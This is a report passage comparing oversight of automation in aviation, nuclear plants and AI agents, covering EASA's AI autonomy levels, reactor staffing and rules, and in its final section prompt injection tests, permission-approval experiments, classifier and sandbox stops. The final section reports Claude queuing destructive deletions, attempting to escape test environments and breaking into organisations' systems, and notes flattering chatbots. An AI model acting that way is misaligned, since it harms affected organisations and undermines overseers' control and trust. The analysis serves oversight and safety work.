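Cabin crew may also miss a pilot who is confused but awake, and many cargo flights carry none.

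The study puts the probability of a sudden and complete collapse among pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million, without giving a unit. If the figure is per flight hour, and the usual limit of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours applies, the whole chain of detection, automatic flight and a woken colleague can fail in at most one of every 1,000 collapses. Few tests could demonstrate that reliability, particularly for the colleague.

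Drowsiness is much more common, and if the pilot at the controls falls asleep while the other pilot rests, nobody is watching the automation. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6*, tested five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator, where the first officer slept while the captain flew. In four of the five crews, pilots reported high fatigue while flying alone, and some believed they had briefly nodded off. Their fatigue is unsurprising because they had arrived at three in the morning, but long-haul crews also fly at night.

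The same experiment examined sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking and can last up to 35 minutes. In three crews, the captain woke the first officer after 67 minutes because the destination had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed a planned rest period of two and a half hours and had the same fire 40 minutes after it ended. The two groups took similar times to respond, but one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, so his captain did the work of both. A comparison of five crews is far too small to show that waking a pilot is harmless, and people judge their own grogginess poorly.

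After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and put on a mask within that time. Toilet breaks are a more ordinary difficulty, because healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits on average and the rest period in the study lasted 150 minutes.

### EASA's decision and the wait for better cockpits

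The researchers concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that one-pilot cruise is as safe as two-pilot flight. They named sleep inertia, the loss of cross-checking and the difficulty of detecting a pilot's incapacity as the main obstacles. EASA accepted the conclusion "with the current cockpit design taken as a reference".

The study could not judge how well the systems supporting a lone pilot would work, because the makers gave the researchers no details of them. Its finding therefore does not establish that the proposal is dangerous. The makers' systems may be better than the study assumed, but the makers have to show this. Nelson's statement that "one pilot means no backup" is too strong for cruise, because a second pilot is on board. It fairly describes the first minutes of an emergency that begins while that pilot is asleep, and airline flights with only one pilot on board.

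The economic case also depends on changing the limits on pilots' duty time. According to the study, there would be no financial benefit under the current limits, and new equipment and training would cost money. Savings would come from letting two pilots fly routes that now need three or four. Pilots in the A350 experiment feared that change. If a flight can reach its destination within the legal hours only by using the rest periods, a first officer might hesitate to wake the captain, because doing so could mean the flight can no longer legally reach its destination.

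Several of those pilots wanted software that would recommend a diversion airport as a "second opinion". This would restore some of the lost cross-check, but in Zhang's experiment most of the pilots who received only recommendations followed a poor one. A second pilot can question both the software and the other pilot, whereas a pilot flying alone would have to check the software's advice and their own decisions without that help.

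EASA has moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). In the meantime, it wants manufacturers to introduce "smart cockpit" technology on two-pilot flights to ease workload and monitor pilots' alertness. Starting with two-pilot flights is sensible because airlines would gain the safety benefit at once, and regulators could learn how often the monitoring fails while a second pilot is still there to notice.

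### How many operators a reactor needs

US regulations set the number of licensed operators by the number of reactors and control rooms. They require two senior operators and two operators for a single running reactor, and two senior operators and three operators when two reactors run from one control room. The table in 10 CFR 50.54(m) has no entry for a control room that runs more than two reactors.

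The American company NuScale designed a plant in which one control room would run up to 12 small reactors, called modules. If the table's pattern of one more operator for each reactor had continued, the plant would have needed 13 operators as well as its senior operators. NuScale instead based its case on the work the crew would have to do:

- After a shutdown, water circulates by natural convection and carries heat from each module into a shared pool, without pumps or outside power. The analysis of design-basis accidents, the ones a plant must be built to withstand, therefore relies on no operator action.
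- Automation does much of the routine work, which leaves the crew mainly to monitor the modules.
- Crews in a simulator of the control room handled demanding events at several modules, so that NuScale could check their workload and performance.

The NRC first accepted a crew of six licensed operators for 12 modules. In 2021 it accepted three, without a separate shift technical advisor.

NuScale makes a strong case that three people can do everything required of them in an accident, because the plant needs so little operator action. Its case is weaker on whether they will notice one another's mistakes, especially without the advisor's independent view. A design that needs no help from operators may also be vulnerable to their interference, as the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island was.

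### What Part 53 allows

The NRC has since included the idea of a plant that stays safe without intervention in Part 53, a new set of general licensing requirements. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRC unveiled the final version on 25 March 2026 and that it takes effect 30 days after publication. American Action Forum dates publication to 30 March, which would put the rule in force from the end of April. Part 53 is optional, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that companies can still apply under the older rules.

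Part 53 defines "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", which Perkins Coie describes as plants whose designs meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to deal with accidents. These plants can use "generally licensed reactor operators". Under the older system, the NRC examines and licenses each operator by name for a particular plant, whereas a general licence covers anyone who meets the conditions in the rule. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) says this reduces the need for site-specific licensing, and PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* says the rule also contemplates smaller crews and remote operation.

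A generally licensed operator still has authority over such a plant, including the power to approve an emergency departure from its licence.

This arrangement relies heavily on the list of accidents that engineers analysed. If the list is complete, the operator's skill matters little to public safety, and an operator a hundred miles away may do as well as one on site. But operators are allowed to depart from a licence to deal with events that nobody foresaw, such as the need to isolate the nitrogen tanks at Three Mile Island. In such an event, a remote operator with less training in that plant would have to make the hardest decision, perhaps over a failing data link. A reactor that shuts down and cools itself would at least give the operator time, which a lone pilot does not have.

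### Purdue's reactor and a simulated controller

In 2026 engineers at Purdue University in Indiana changed the power of the university's research reactor, PUR-1, remotely and automatically in real time. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, describes this as a first for the United States. PUR-1 sits in a pool of water and produces about 10 kilowatts of heat. A large power reactor produces about 3 million kilowatts and needs cooling long after it shuts down. PUR-1 produces so little heat after shutdown that there is hardly any risk of the overheating that destroyed the core at Three Mile Island.

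The reactor was not necessarily unattended during the remote test. Federal rules require a licensed operator at the controls whenever a research reactor runs, and other equipment may affect the reactor's power only with that person's knowledge and consent. Unless the NRC waived those rules for the test, a person in the control room kept the authority to decide while the commands came from elsewhere. The test is evidence that the commands and the equipment work together, but it provides little evidence of how a distant operator would cope with a fault or how a power plant would manage with nobody on site.

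Machine-learned control is further from use. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model (360 million parameters) to change a simulated reactor's power by moving its control rods. The model first learned the form of valid rod commands, then which commands go with which changes in power. The researchers tested it by running each command in a physics simulator and checking whether the reactor's power ended close enough to the target.

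With 1,000 training examples, the model came within 1% of the target power in 6% of runs. With 100,000 examples, it did so in 92% and no longer missed by more than 10% in any run. The training examples covered four ways of moving the rods in roughly equal numbers, but the model ended up moving a single group of rods in 95% of runs. This made it more consistent, but it also means the tests provide little evidence about what the model would do if that group jammed.

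The researchers tested 2,000 runs at each training size. With no large miss in 2,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 2,000, or about one in 670. It would take about 3 million runs without a large miss to show that the rate is below one in a million, the level Bye gives for nuclear process control, and the result would apply only to the conditions in the simulator.

Lee and colleagues state that their results cover a single-step task in normal simulated conditions and do not address abnormal operation, faulty sensors or the model's uncertainty. They propose the model as one component alongside independent checks, and a separate protection system could shut the reactor down after a bad command. A licensed plant would also need evidence that the model behaves acceptably when a sensor fails, as one did at Beznau, and that an operator can recognise a bad command in time to stop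 it, which the study could not test because it included no operators.

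## European and American rules for AI that advises or acts

Before an AI system can assist a lone pilot or advise a reactor crew, its maker has to convince a regulator that it is safe enough. Regulators are still deciding what evidence to ask for. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules specifically for AI and grades each system by how much it decides. American regulators have mostly tried to fit AI into rules written for conventional equipment.

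### EASA's six levels

EASA defined its levels in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024). It started from the four kinds of work that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens identified, then added authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The levels apply only to systems that contain a machine-learned model, so they do not cover TCAS, MCAS or Garmin Autoland.

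| Level | What the AI does | Pilot's authority | Cockpit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Marks airports where fog is likely within the hour |
| 1B | Helps the pilot choose an action | Full | Suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes |
| 2A | Acts, and may decide, while the pilot can check every decision | Full | Continues an automatic landing unless the pilot chooses to climb away |
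| 2B | Takes some decisions by itself, while the pilot can stop any action | Partial | Manages speed in a descent while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while the pilot steps in after an alert | Limited | Flies the cruise while the only pilot sleeps |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody supervising | None | Lands a cargo aircraft with nobody aboard or watching from the ground |

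The examples for 1B, 2A and 2B come from EASA, and the others are illustrations.

1A and 1B differ in the kind of help the system gives, but the pilot makes every decision in both. A system that shows only some of the possible options still counts as 1B. A pilot with full authority may still miss an option the system leaves out, as pilots in Zhang's experiment did when they overlooked Berlin.

At 2A the AI begins to act, within a division of tasks that its designers fixed in advance. At 2B that division can change during the flight, and the AI makes some decisions without the pilot's prior approval. The pilot can still stop any action, but may learn of a decision only when the aircraft starts to carry it out.

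The machine's decision takes precedence over the pilot's only at Level 3. With a 2B system, the pilot has what EASA calls "partial" authority but can still overrule the system whenever he or she notices a disagreement. At 3A, the pilot can override only selected decisions, and only when safety requires it. An alert normally prompts the pilot to step in, so this remaining authority is of little use if the alert fails. At 3B, no human oversees the system's decisions.

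Level 2A covers both an AI that carries out an action the pilot has chosen and an AI that decides and acts unless the pilot overrides it. A regulator therefore cannot tell from the level alone whether a system will act if a startled pilot fails to respond.

A level also does not measure how much harm a failure could do. Aviation engineers rate that with development assurance levels, which run from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Under Issue 02, EASA will at first limit models trained on labelled examples to C or below, and models that find patterns in unlabelled data to D. The model must also be frozen when EASA approves it, so it cannot keep learning in service.

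These limits depend on an accurate hazard assessment. Level C corresponds roughly to a "major" failure, which is how Boeing classified a false activation of MCAS. A machine-learned system whose hazard was underrated in the same way could have passed EASA's limit.

### A diversion adviser under these rules

Suppose a company trains a model on records of past flights to rank airports when a crew has to divert. The ranking appears on a tablet, and the pilots enter their choice into the flight computer by hand. This is a 1B system. If the company adds a button that loads the chosen route, the level becomes debatable, because EASA assigns the automatic execution of a pilot's decision to 2A, but a note in the same concept paper allows some automatic action at Level 1. When in doubt, the company should assume the higher level. That seems right here, since the Beznau supervisor entered the wrong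 emergency procedure by clicking a similar button.

The company would first have to declare the adviser's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is built and tested to work. These might include the aircraft type, the region, the range of winds and the maximum age of the weather reports. Some limits depend on others; for example, a crosswind that is acceptable on a dry runway may be too strong on a wet one. The list should also include a live feed of other aircraft's diversions, which Zhang's program lacked. However, declaring the domain would not protect pilots from gaps that the company failed to list.

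EASA next wants evidence that the training data represent that domain. Suppose the company has records of 100,000 diversions, 100 of which happened when a major airport closed and many flights diverted at once. If it keeps 15% of the records for the final test, only about 15 of the test cases will involve such a closure. Even if the adviser gets all 15 right, its true error rate in these cases could be as high as 18% (the 95% upper limit). Its average score could still be excellent, because the other 14,985 test cases don't involve such a closure.

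The labels matter as much as the number of records. If the company treats the airport each crew chose as the correct answer, the model will learn crews' habits, including going to the usual alternative when everyone else is going there too. Experienced pilots could instead judge each case afterwards, but that costs more, and they will sometimes disagree.

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how the AI produced a result, at the right level of detail and at the right time. An accident investigator may need to know how each input affected the AI's ranking of diversion airports. A pilot with ten minutes to decide needs something like "Hanover: 14 minutes, fuel sufficient, no data on other diversions". The note about missing data is the most useful part because the pilot can see from it what to ask air traffic control.

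Developers must also analyse what happens when inputs fall outside the declared domain. If the traffic feed stops, the adviser should withdraw its ranking or clearly mark it as incomplete. An alert for every late weather report would be a nuisance, so the company has to decide which gaps could change the recommendation.

Pilots can override a 1B adviser simply by choosing another airport, but in practice they need facts about the airports it ranked low or left out. The company must state what training and skill it assumes the pilots have, and involve pilots in design and testing. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react to MCAS show why a regulator should test such a statement before accepting it.

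In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggested asking applicants whether the human role they expect is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. For the adviser, the most direct test would be to give crews some wrong rankings in a simulator and count how many the crews follow.

After approval, the company would have to watch for changes that make the training data outdated, such as a new runway or different traffic patterns. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as requiring measurable performance indicators, traceable records and controlled updates. Useful records would include which recommendations crews rejected and whether they were right to do so.

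### Guidance, proposals and the EU AI Act

The adviser's maker cannot yet look these demands up in a finished regulation.

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance on Levels 1 and 2 |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposed specifications for trustworthy AI |
| Concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance that adds Level 3 |

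EASA says that certification projects already apply the guidance in its first two concept papers through special conditions. The agency sets these requirements for a single project when its general rules do not cover a new feature.

EASA's 2025 proposal was its first on AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the public would have three months to comment, but the consultation closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 sets of rules that the agency intends to amend, including those for airworthiness, air operations and pilot licensing.

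Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects to approve no Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035 and no Level 3B systems before 2050. Developers are already working on AI for cockpits. Ryan describes FOR-DEC AI, a system from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. It was a finalist in a competition at EASA's 2026 AI conference. Kairós describes the pilot as the decision-maker, which would make the system Level 1B if it takes no actions itself.

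The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, but most of them do not apply directly to AI in certified aircraft. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that lawmakers must take those requirements into account when they write aviation rules for AI used as a safety component. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

Article 14, which belongs to that part, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They should also stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Level 1 and 2 systems can meet these requirements if the pilot has enough time and information. Level 3B systems would find it much harder because nobody supervises them.

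EASA (2026) said in announcing proposed Issue 03 that Level 3 would permit operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises the draft's opening chapters, EASA suggests two ways to oversee Level 3 systems. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system sends an alert, while in delegated oversight a separate system monitors the Level 3 system instead of a person.

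Delegating oversight of an AI to another system stretches the meaning of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which concerns oversight by people. EASA has some flexibility because aviation rules must take the article into account but need not copy it. It is also technically difficult to make the overseeing system independent of the AI it monitors. If both were trained on the same data, they could miss the same danger.

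The blog post also describes a proposed credit for "net safety benefit". An AI system that makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, unless its failure could be catastrophic. A good argument for the credit is that people also die when a strict standard keeps a helpful system out of the cockpit. But the developer would need more than a short simulator trial to show that the benefit is real and lasts.

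### How nuclear regulators relate evidence to risk

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper sorts AI systems by how much a failure would matter and how independently the AI works. It is neither a set of requirements nor official guidance.

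| | AI informs or assists people | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety or security | Region 1: most flexibility. Example: searching old maintenance records | Region 2: people have less time to correct faults. Example: filing routine reports automatically |
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region 3: people must verify outputs thoroughly. Example: helping to design a safety system | Region 4: the AI must work, or a sturdier system must contain its failure. Example: controlling or protecting a reactor |

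The examples for regions 1 and 2 are illustrations. Scrutiny increases towards region 4, but the regulators give no figures for how much evidence each region needs.

Regions 3 and 4 differ in whether people can check the output in a reasonable time. The same adviser could therefore belong in either, depending on the emergency. A crew has time to check an early warning of a small leak, such as PRO-AID's, but would have little chance to check a recommendation to cut off emergency cooling two minutes into an accident. EASA classes an adviser as 1B however little time the pilot has, so its levels do not reflect this difference.

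A low-risk classification can also be wrong. The regulators describe an AI system that analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. Nobody would have thought of this software as part of reactor safety, but with less maintenance the turbine might shut down more often, which would trip the reactor and make extra demands on its protection system.

The regulators found no specific standard for an AI adviser in a control room. They would expect the plant's owner to start from existing standards for control rooms and software, identify what these do not cover, and find ways to limit the remaining risk. They also remind owners that engineering standards favour the simplest technology that does the job, which may not be AI.

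Their most demanding point is that no method exists to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. A cautious owner would have to assume that the AI could fail at any time. If a conventional device limits the AI's outputs to a safe range, that device must meet the whole safety target by itself. This works for a controller when engineers can define a safe range for its output, such as a pump's speed. It works less well for advice, because the same advice, such as stopping an injection pump, can be right in one accident and disastrous in another.

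Reactor operators can memorise the logic of conventional circuits and notice when one malfunctions, but they cannot do this with a neural network, so they may trust it too little or too much. In their paper, the regulators therefore ask developers to decide how an operator will know to intervene, how control passes between the operator and the AI, and when the AI may take it back. These plans should also cover partial handovers, which Garmin Autoland did not offer the King Air crew.

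### The NRC and the FAA start from existing rules

In October 2024 the NRC published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply with the regulations. According to the NRC's summary, the framework is generally sufficient for AI, but some areas need clarification. Matt Dennis, an NRC data scientist and one of the joint paper's main authors, called the regulations "fairly flexible" in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025).

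The review identified possible gaps in 71 guides, about one in seven. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) groups them into eight categories. One is "implied manual actions", where a guide is written on the assumption that a person does the work. Others concern testing before and during operation, critical software, and training. Nuclear Engineering International describes a less obvious gap in guides meant to keep the control room's air breathable in an accident. If AI ran the plant with nobody there, that guidance might need to focus on protecting the equipment.

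An NRC working group then considered nine ways to fill the gaps. It ranked writing new regulations among the least desirable, along with relying on industry standards and doing nothing. It preferred forms of guidance, starting with the uses that plants are most likely to propose. Guidance is quicker to write than regulations and easier to revise when the technology changes. But a company applying now may not know when its evidence is complete, and Dennis acknowledges that NRC reviewers have the same difficulty without guidance.

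Practice cases could help both sides. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international project in which participants worked through a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in real time. The NRC's current work with France and Germany is less closely related to control-room operations, since it concerns software that helps regulators analyse text such as event reports.

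The NRC has begun to replace "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", in its documents. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September 2026 and says that both terms refer to the same technologies. The new name does not mean that the commission has approved more capable systems.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) contains principles rather than binding rules. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing and so needs continuing assurance. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must remain with the people who design and use it. The FAA intends to work within its existing certification system and gain experience with lower-risk uses first. The roadmap has no equivalent of EASA's six levels, so a maker cannot look up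 in a table how much authority its system may have.

### What aviation professionals accept and what pilots oppose

EASA (2025) surveyed aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI. Their average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, slightly above the middle of the scale. About two-thirds rejected at least one use, so the average rejection rate per use could have been anywhere from 8%, if each of them rejected only one, to 67%, if they all rejected all eight. Respondents also worried that people would lose skills as AI took over their tasks, a problem Bainbridge had predicted for conventional automation.

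The European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations have gone further in a joint paper, summarised by de Vos (2026) in *AI Must Support, Not Replace*. They want AI to offer options, not directives, and pilots to be able to override it at all times. They also reject "black box" systems whose reasoning nobody can examine.

The icing experiment gives some support to the preference for options, but a list of options would defeat the purpose of a collision-avoidance system like TCAS. The associations' principle is better suited to a system that advises pilots on diversions than to one that warns them of collisions.

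Their demand for a permanent override is stricter than current practice for conventional software, since regulators accept the hard limits on an Airbus. The European Cockpit Association also argues that AI should meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, but this alone would not rule out an AI with a hard limit. A better reason for the stricter rule is that engineers can examine conventional logic line by line, although that did not prevent the dive on Qantas flight 72.

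The associations disagree with EASA about black-box models. EASA accepts in Issue 02 that developers may not always be able to explain a model fully, and would allow them to manage the remaining risk by other means. A strict reading of the associations' position would exclude many neural networks, however well they performed in tests. The choice between these positions depends partly on whether pilots can check the result independently. They can check a recommended airport against the weather and fuel figures, but not the output of a learned controller that moves the elevators many times a second.

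The associations also insist that authority should match accountability, and this is their strongest objection to Level 2B. At that level, EASA keeps the pilot accountable for the operation while giving the AI authority over some decisions. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that it cautions against giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. EASA answers that the pilot can stop any action. That makes it fair to hold the pilot accountable when there is time to notice and judge the action, but a pilot who learns of a bad decision a few seconds before its effects become irreversible has very little control over the outcome.

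## Which lessons hold for AI assistants and agents

Far more people use AI at a desk than in a cockpit or a control room. They ask assistants built on language models to answer questions and write code, and they let agents run commands, edit files and use websites for them. These users don't need a license, and most of their mistakes do less harm than an aircraft crash. But they also have to decide when to trust a machine and when to stop it, and several researchers have argued that the makers of these systems should apply lessons from aviation and nuclear power.

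### The published arguments

Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) asked whether competition was pushing aviation companies to compromise on the safety of AI. He found little sign of it, because the industry was adopting AI slowly. This finding may not hold for AI assistants, because aviation companies need a regulator's approval before they can sell an aircraft, while the makers of AI assistants usually don't need approval to release a model.

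In *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies committee studying military AI said that people should generally have authority over AI, for ethical and practical reasons. It also concluded from 30 years of research that people are poor at monitoring complex automation, and that they cannot judge an AI system's recommendations independently because those recommendations influence their thinking. The committee would therefore give final authority to people it expects to monitor poorly, and it thought this would work only if they could predict what the AI will do, trust it to the right degree, decide well with its help and take control in time.

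Many companies call their AI assistants co-pilots. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz (2023) use the metaphor to argue that AI should support a person who stays in charge, as a co-pilot supports a pilot. They also mention that a good co-pilot speaks up. Investigators of the 1977 Tenerife collision, the deadliest accident in aviation history, cited the junior crew's reluctance to challenge their captain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' behaviour more often than other people did, and users trusted those chatbots more. An assistant that people enjoy using may therefore fail to challenge them when it should.

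These are arguments by analogy, and the strength of each depends on the particular practice someone wants to copy. Four practices from nuclear power and aviation are specific enough to test.

### Deciding in advance who prevails

After the Überlingen collision, in which one crew obeyed the collision avoidance system and the other obeyed the controller, regulators gave the system's advice priority over the controller's instructions. The accident shows that everyone involved must know the order of authority, but not that a person must always be at the top. Sellen and Horvitz do want a person at the top because that makes clear who is accountable, though they concede that it will not always produce the better decision.

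An assistant needs a longer ranking of instruction sources than a cockpit does, because it receives instructions from the user, the employer's settings, and the web pages and files it reads. An attacker can hide commands in those pages, a technique called prompt injection. The assistant should give no authority to instructions it finds in web pages or files.

It is harder to make a model keep to that rule. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commissioned from Trajectory Labs, who ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models protected by an automated check, while 42 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar check. But the ten runs of each scenario repeat the same attack. Counting only the 72 scenarios, the Claude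 result is compatible with about 4% of such attacks getting through (3 ÷ 72).

The order of authority must also cover refusals. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the automated check should never approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them must switch to another mode or run the command personally. Boeing's soft limits work similarly, in that the person can still override them but is unlikely to do so by accident.

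### What a click on "approve" is worth

The Beznau crews caught their procedure software's mistakes because they had several minutes and could check its output against other instruments. This is a reason for AI agents to ask for a person's approval only when that person has time and independent evidence to judge the request.

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its users before running a command or changing a file, and they approved 97% of these requests. This does not prove that they were careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9%. To find out what reviewers miss, someone has to plant a dangerous command and check whether they approve it.

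Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. They blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check, a classifier that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals give the full breakdown:

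| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The bottom row matters most for judging whether people and machines catch each other's mistakes. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped six of them. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16. Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

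Testers also got worse at blocking dangerous commands during a session. They blocked about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with Bainbridge's point about monitoring.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption. The testers were also not protecting their own projects, and people may check a command more carefully when it could delete their own work. But many real users had already stopped checking. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let it run almost anything without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

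Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence, because users chose between manual approval and the classifier, and the two groups may have been doing different work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting a task. This suggests that people do think about a request when it comes rarely and concerns something they understand, though the figure doesn't measure safety, because some of the rejected plans were probably just inefficient. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving toward this kind of approval request. An agent would finish a logical unit of work before showing all the changes together, and users would record their own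 view before seeing the agent's recommendation, as some pilots in Zhang's experiment suggested.

Independent evidence is harder to supply. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. But reviewing code they had not written was difficult, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. If the agent also wrote the tests, the same misunderstanding can make both the code and the tests wrong, and the developer is like a supervisor who checks COMPRO by rereading COMPRO's own logic. An assistant that asks for approval should show something its own reasoning did not produce, such as the actual list of files it will delete or the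 address to which it will send data.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for individual subscribers and small teams, so most actions no longer wait for a person's approval. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This division of work is reasonable given the results of Anthropic's experiment, provided the reviews stay rare enough for people to take them seriously.

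### Stopping an agent that does not cooperate

A reactor trip cuts the current that holds up the control rods, and it needs no response from the reactor to work. An agent needs a similar stop, outside anything it can edit or persuade. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one for the company's internal tests. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, a classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

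Blocking comes first because an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone can stop it. Inside Anthropic, Claude once tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The check flagged the commands before they ran, whereas a person watching the screen would have had only seconds to understand them.

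Stopping an agent is harder than dropping control rods because stopping is not always safe. The cutout switches on the 737 MAX stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim that the Ethiopian crew needed. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave two incomplete copies, so a way to stop the agent has to be paired with backups and a tested way to undo its work. Claude Code's classifier now checks for unsaved changes before it allows a command that could discard them.

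The classifier is also a learned model and makes mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with synthetic examples of bad agent behaviour, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Those examples were harder than normal traffic, but no nuclear regulator would accept such a figure for a protection system. A sandbox is more like a trip breaker, because it closes off parts of the computer or network whatever the model attempts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for every new capability. That extra work seems worthwhile for irreversible actions, because a sandbox does not depend on judging the agent's intentions.

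### Learning from near misses

The crew of Lion Air 610 did not know how the previous crew had coped with MCAS because a log entry was incomplete. Aviation tries to catch such warnings through anonymous reports, which anyone working in the system can file without fear of punishment and which analysts search for signs of trouble before an accident (University of North Dakota, *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, 2025). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that researchers already look to the nuclear and aviation industries for a way to report AI accidents and near misses.

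AI companies have an advantage in investigating incidents because an agent leaves a transcript of its actions, so investigators need not rely on a frightened crew's memory. But the relevant transcripts can be hard to find. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. According to SecurityWeek, the search missed a batch that contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found the batch in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents, so the outside investigation helped uncover the fourth case before it had produced any findings.

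Public records contain less detail. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the first three break-ins to misconfigured test environments. An AI system wrote the entry's summary. Such a database can show that an incident happened, but finding out why requires an investigator with access to the transcripts.

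A useful reporting scheme for assistants would also collect the actions that a classifier or a user blocked, since these are the near misses. It would need to share these reports with other companies whose models might fail in the same way. Users who report their own part in an incident would need protection, because a developer whose agent has deleted the company's data, for example, has good reason to keep quiet.

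### Where the comparison breaks down

A collision avoidance system has one task, but a general assistant may help with a tax return and a chemistry question in the same hour, so its maker cannot declare the kind of operational design domain that EASA asks for. Mykel Kochenderfer, whose early work led to ACAS X, says in Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* that what counts as safe also depends on the application, and that aviation defines safety in physical terms. Mitchell and colleagues say that nobody can list in advance all the sequences of actions an agent might take.

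The best way to narrow an agent's domain is to limit the actions it can take, whatever subject it works on. For example, an agent could be allowed to read a company's accounts but not make payments. Such limits work for actions but do little about bad advice, since a wrong answer about a medicine causes harm when someone believes it and acts on it.

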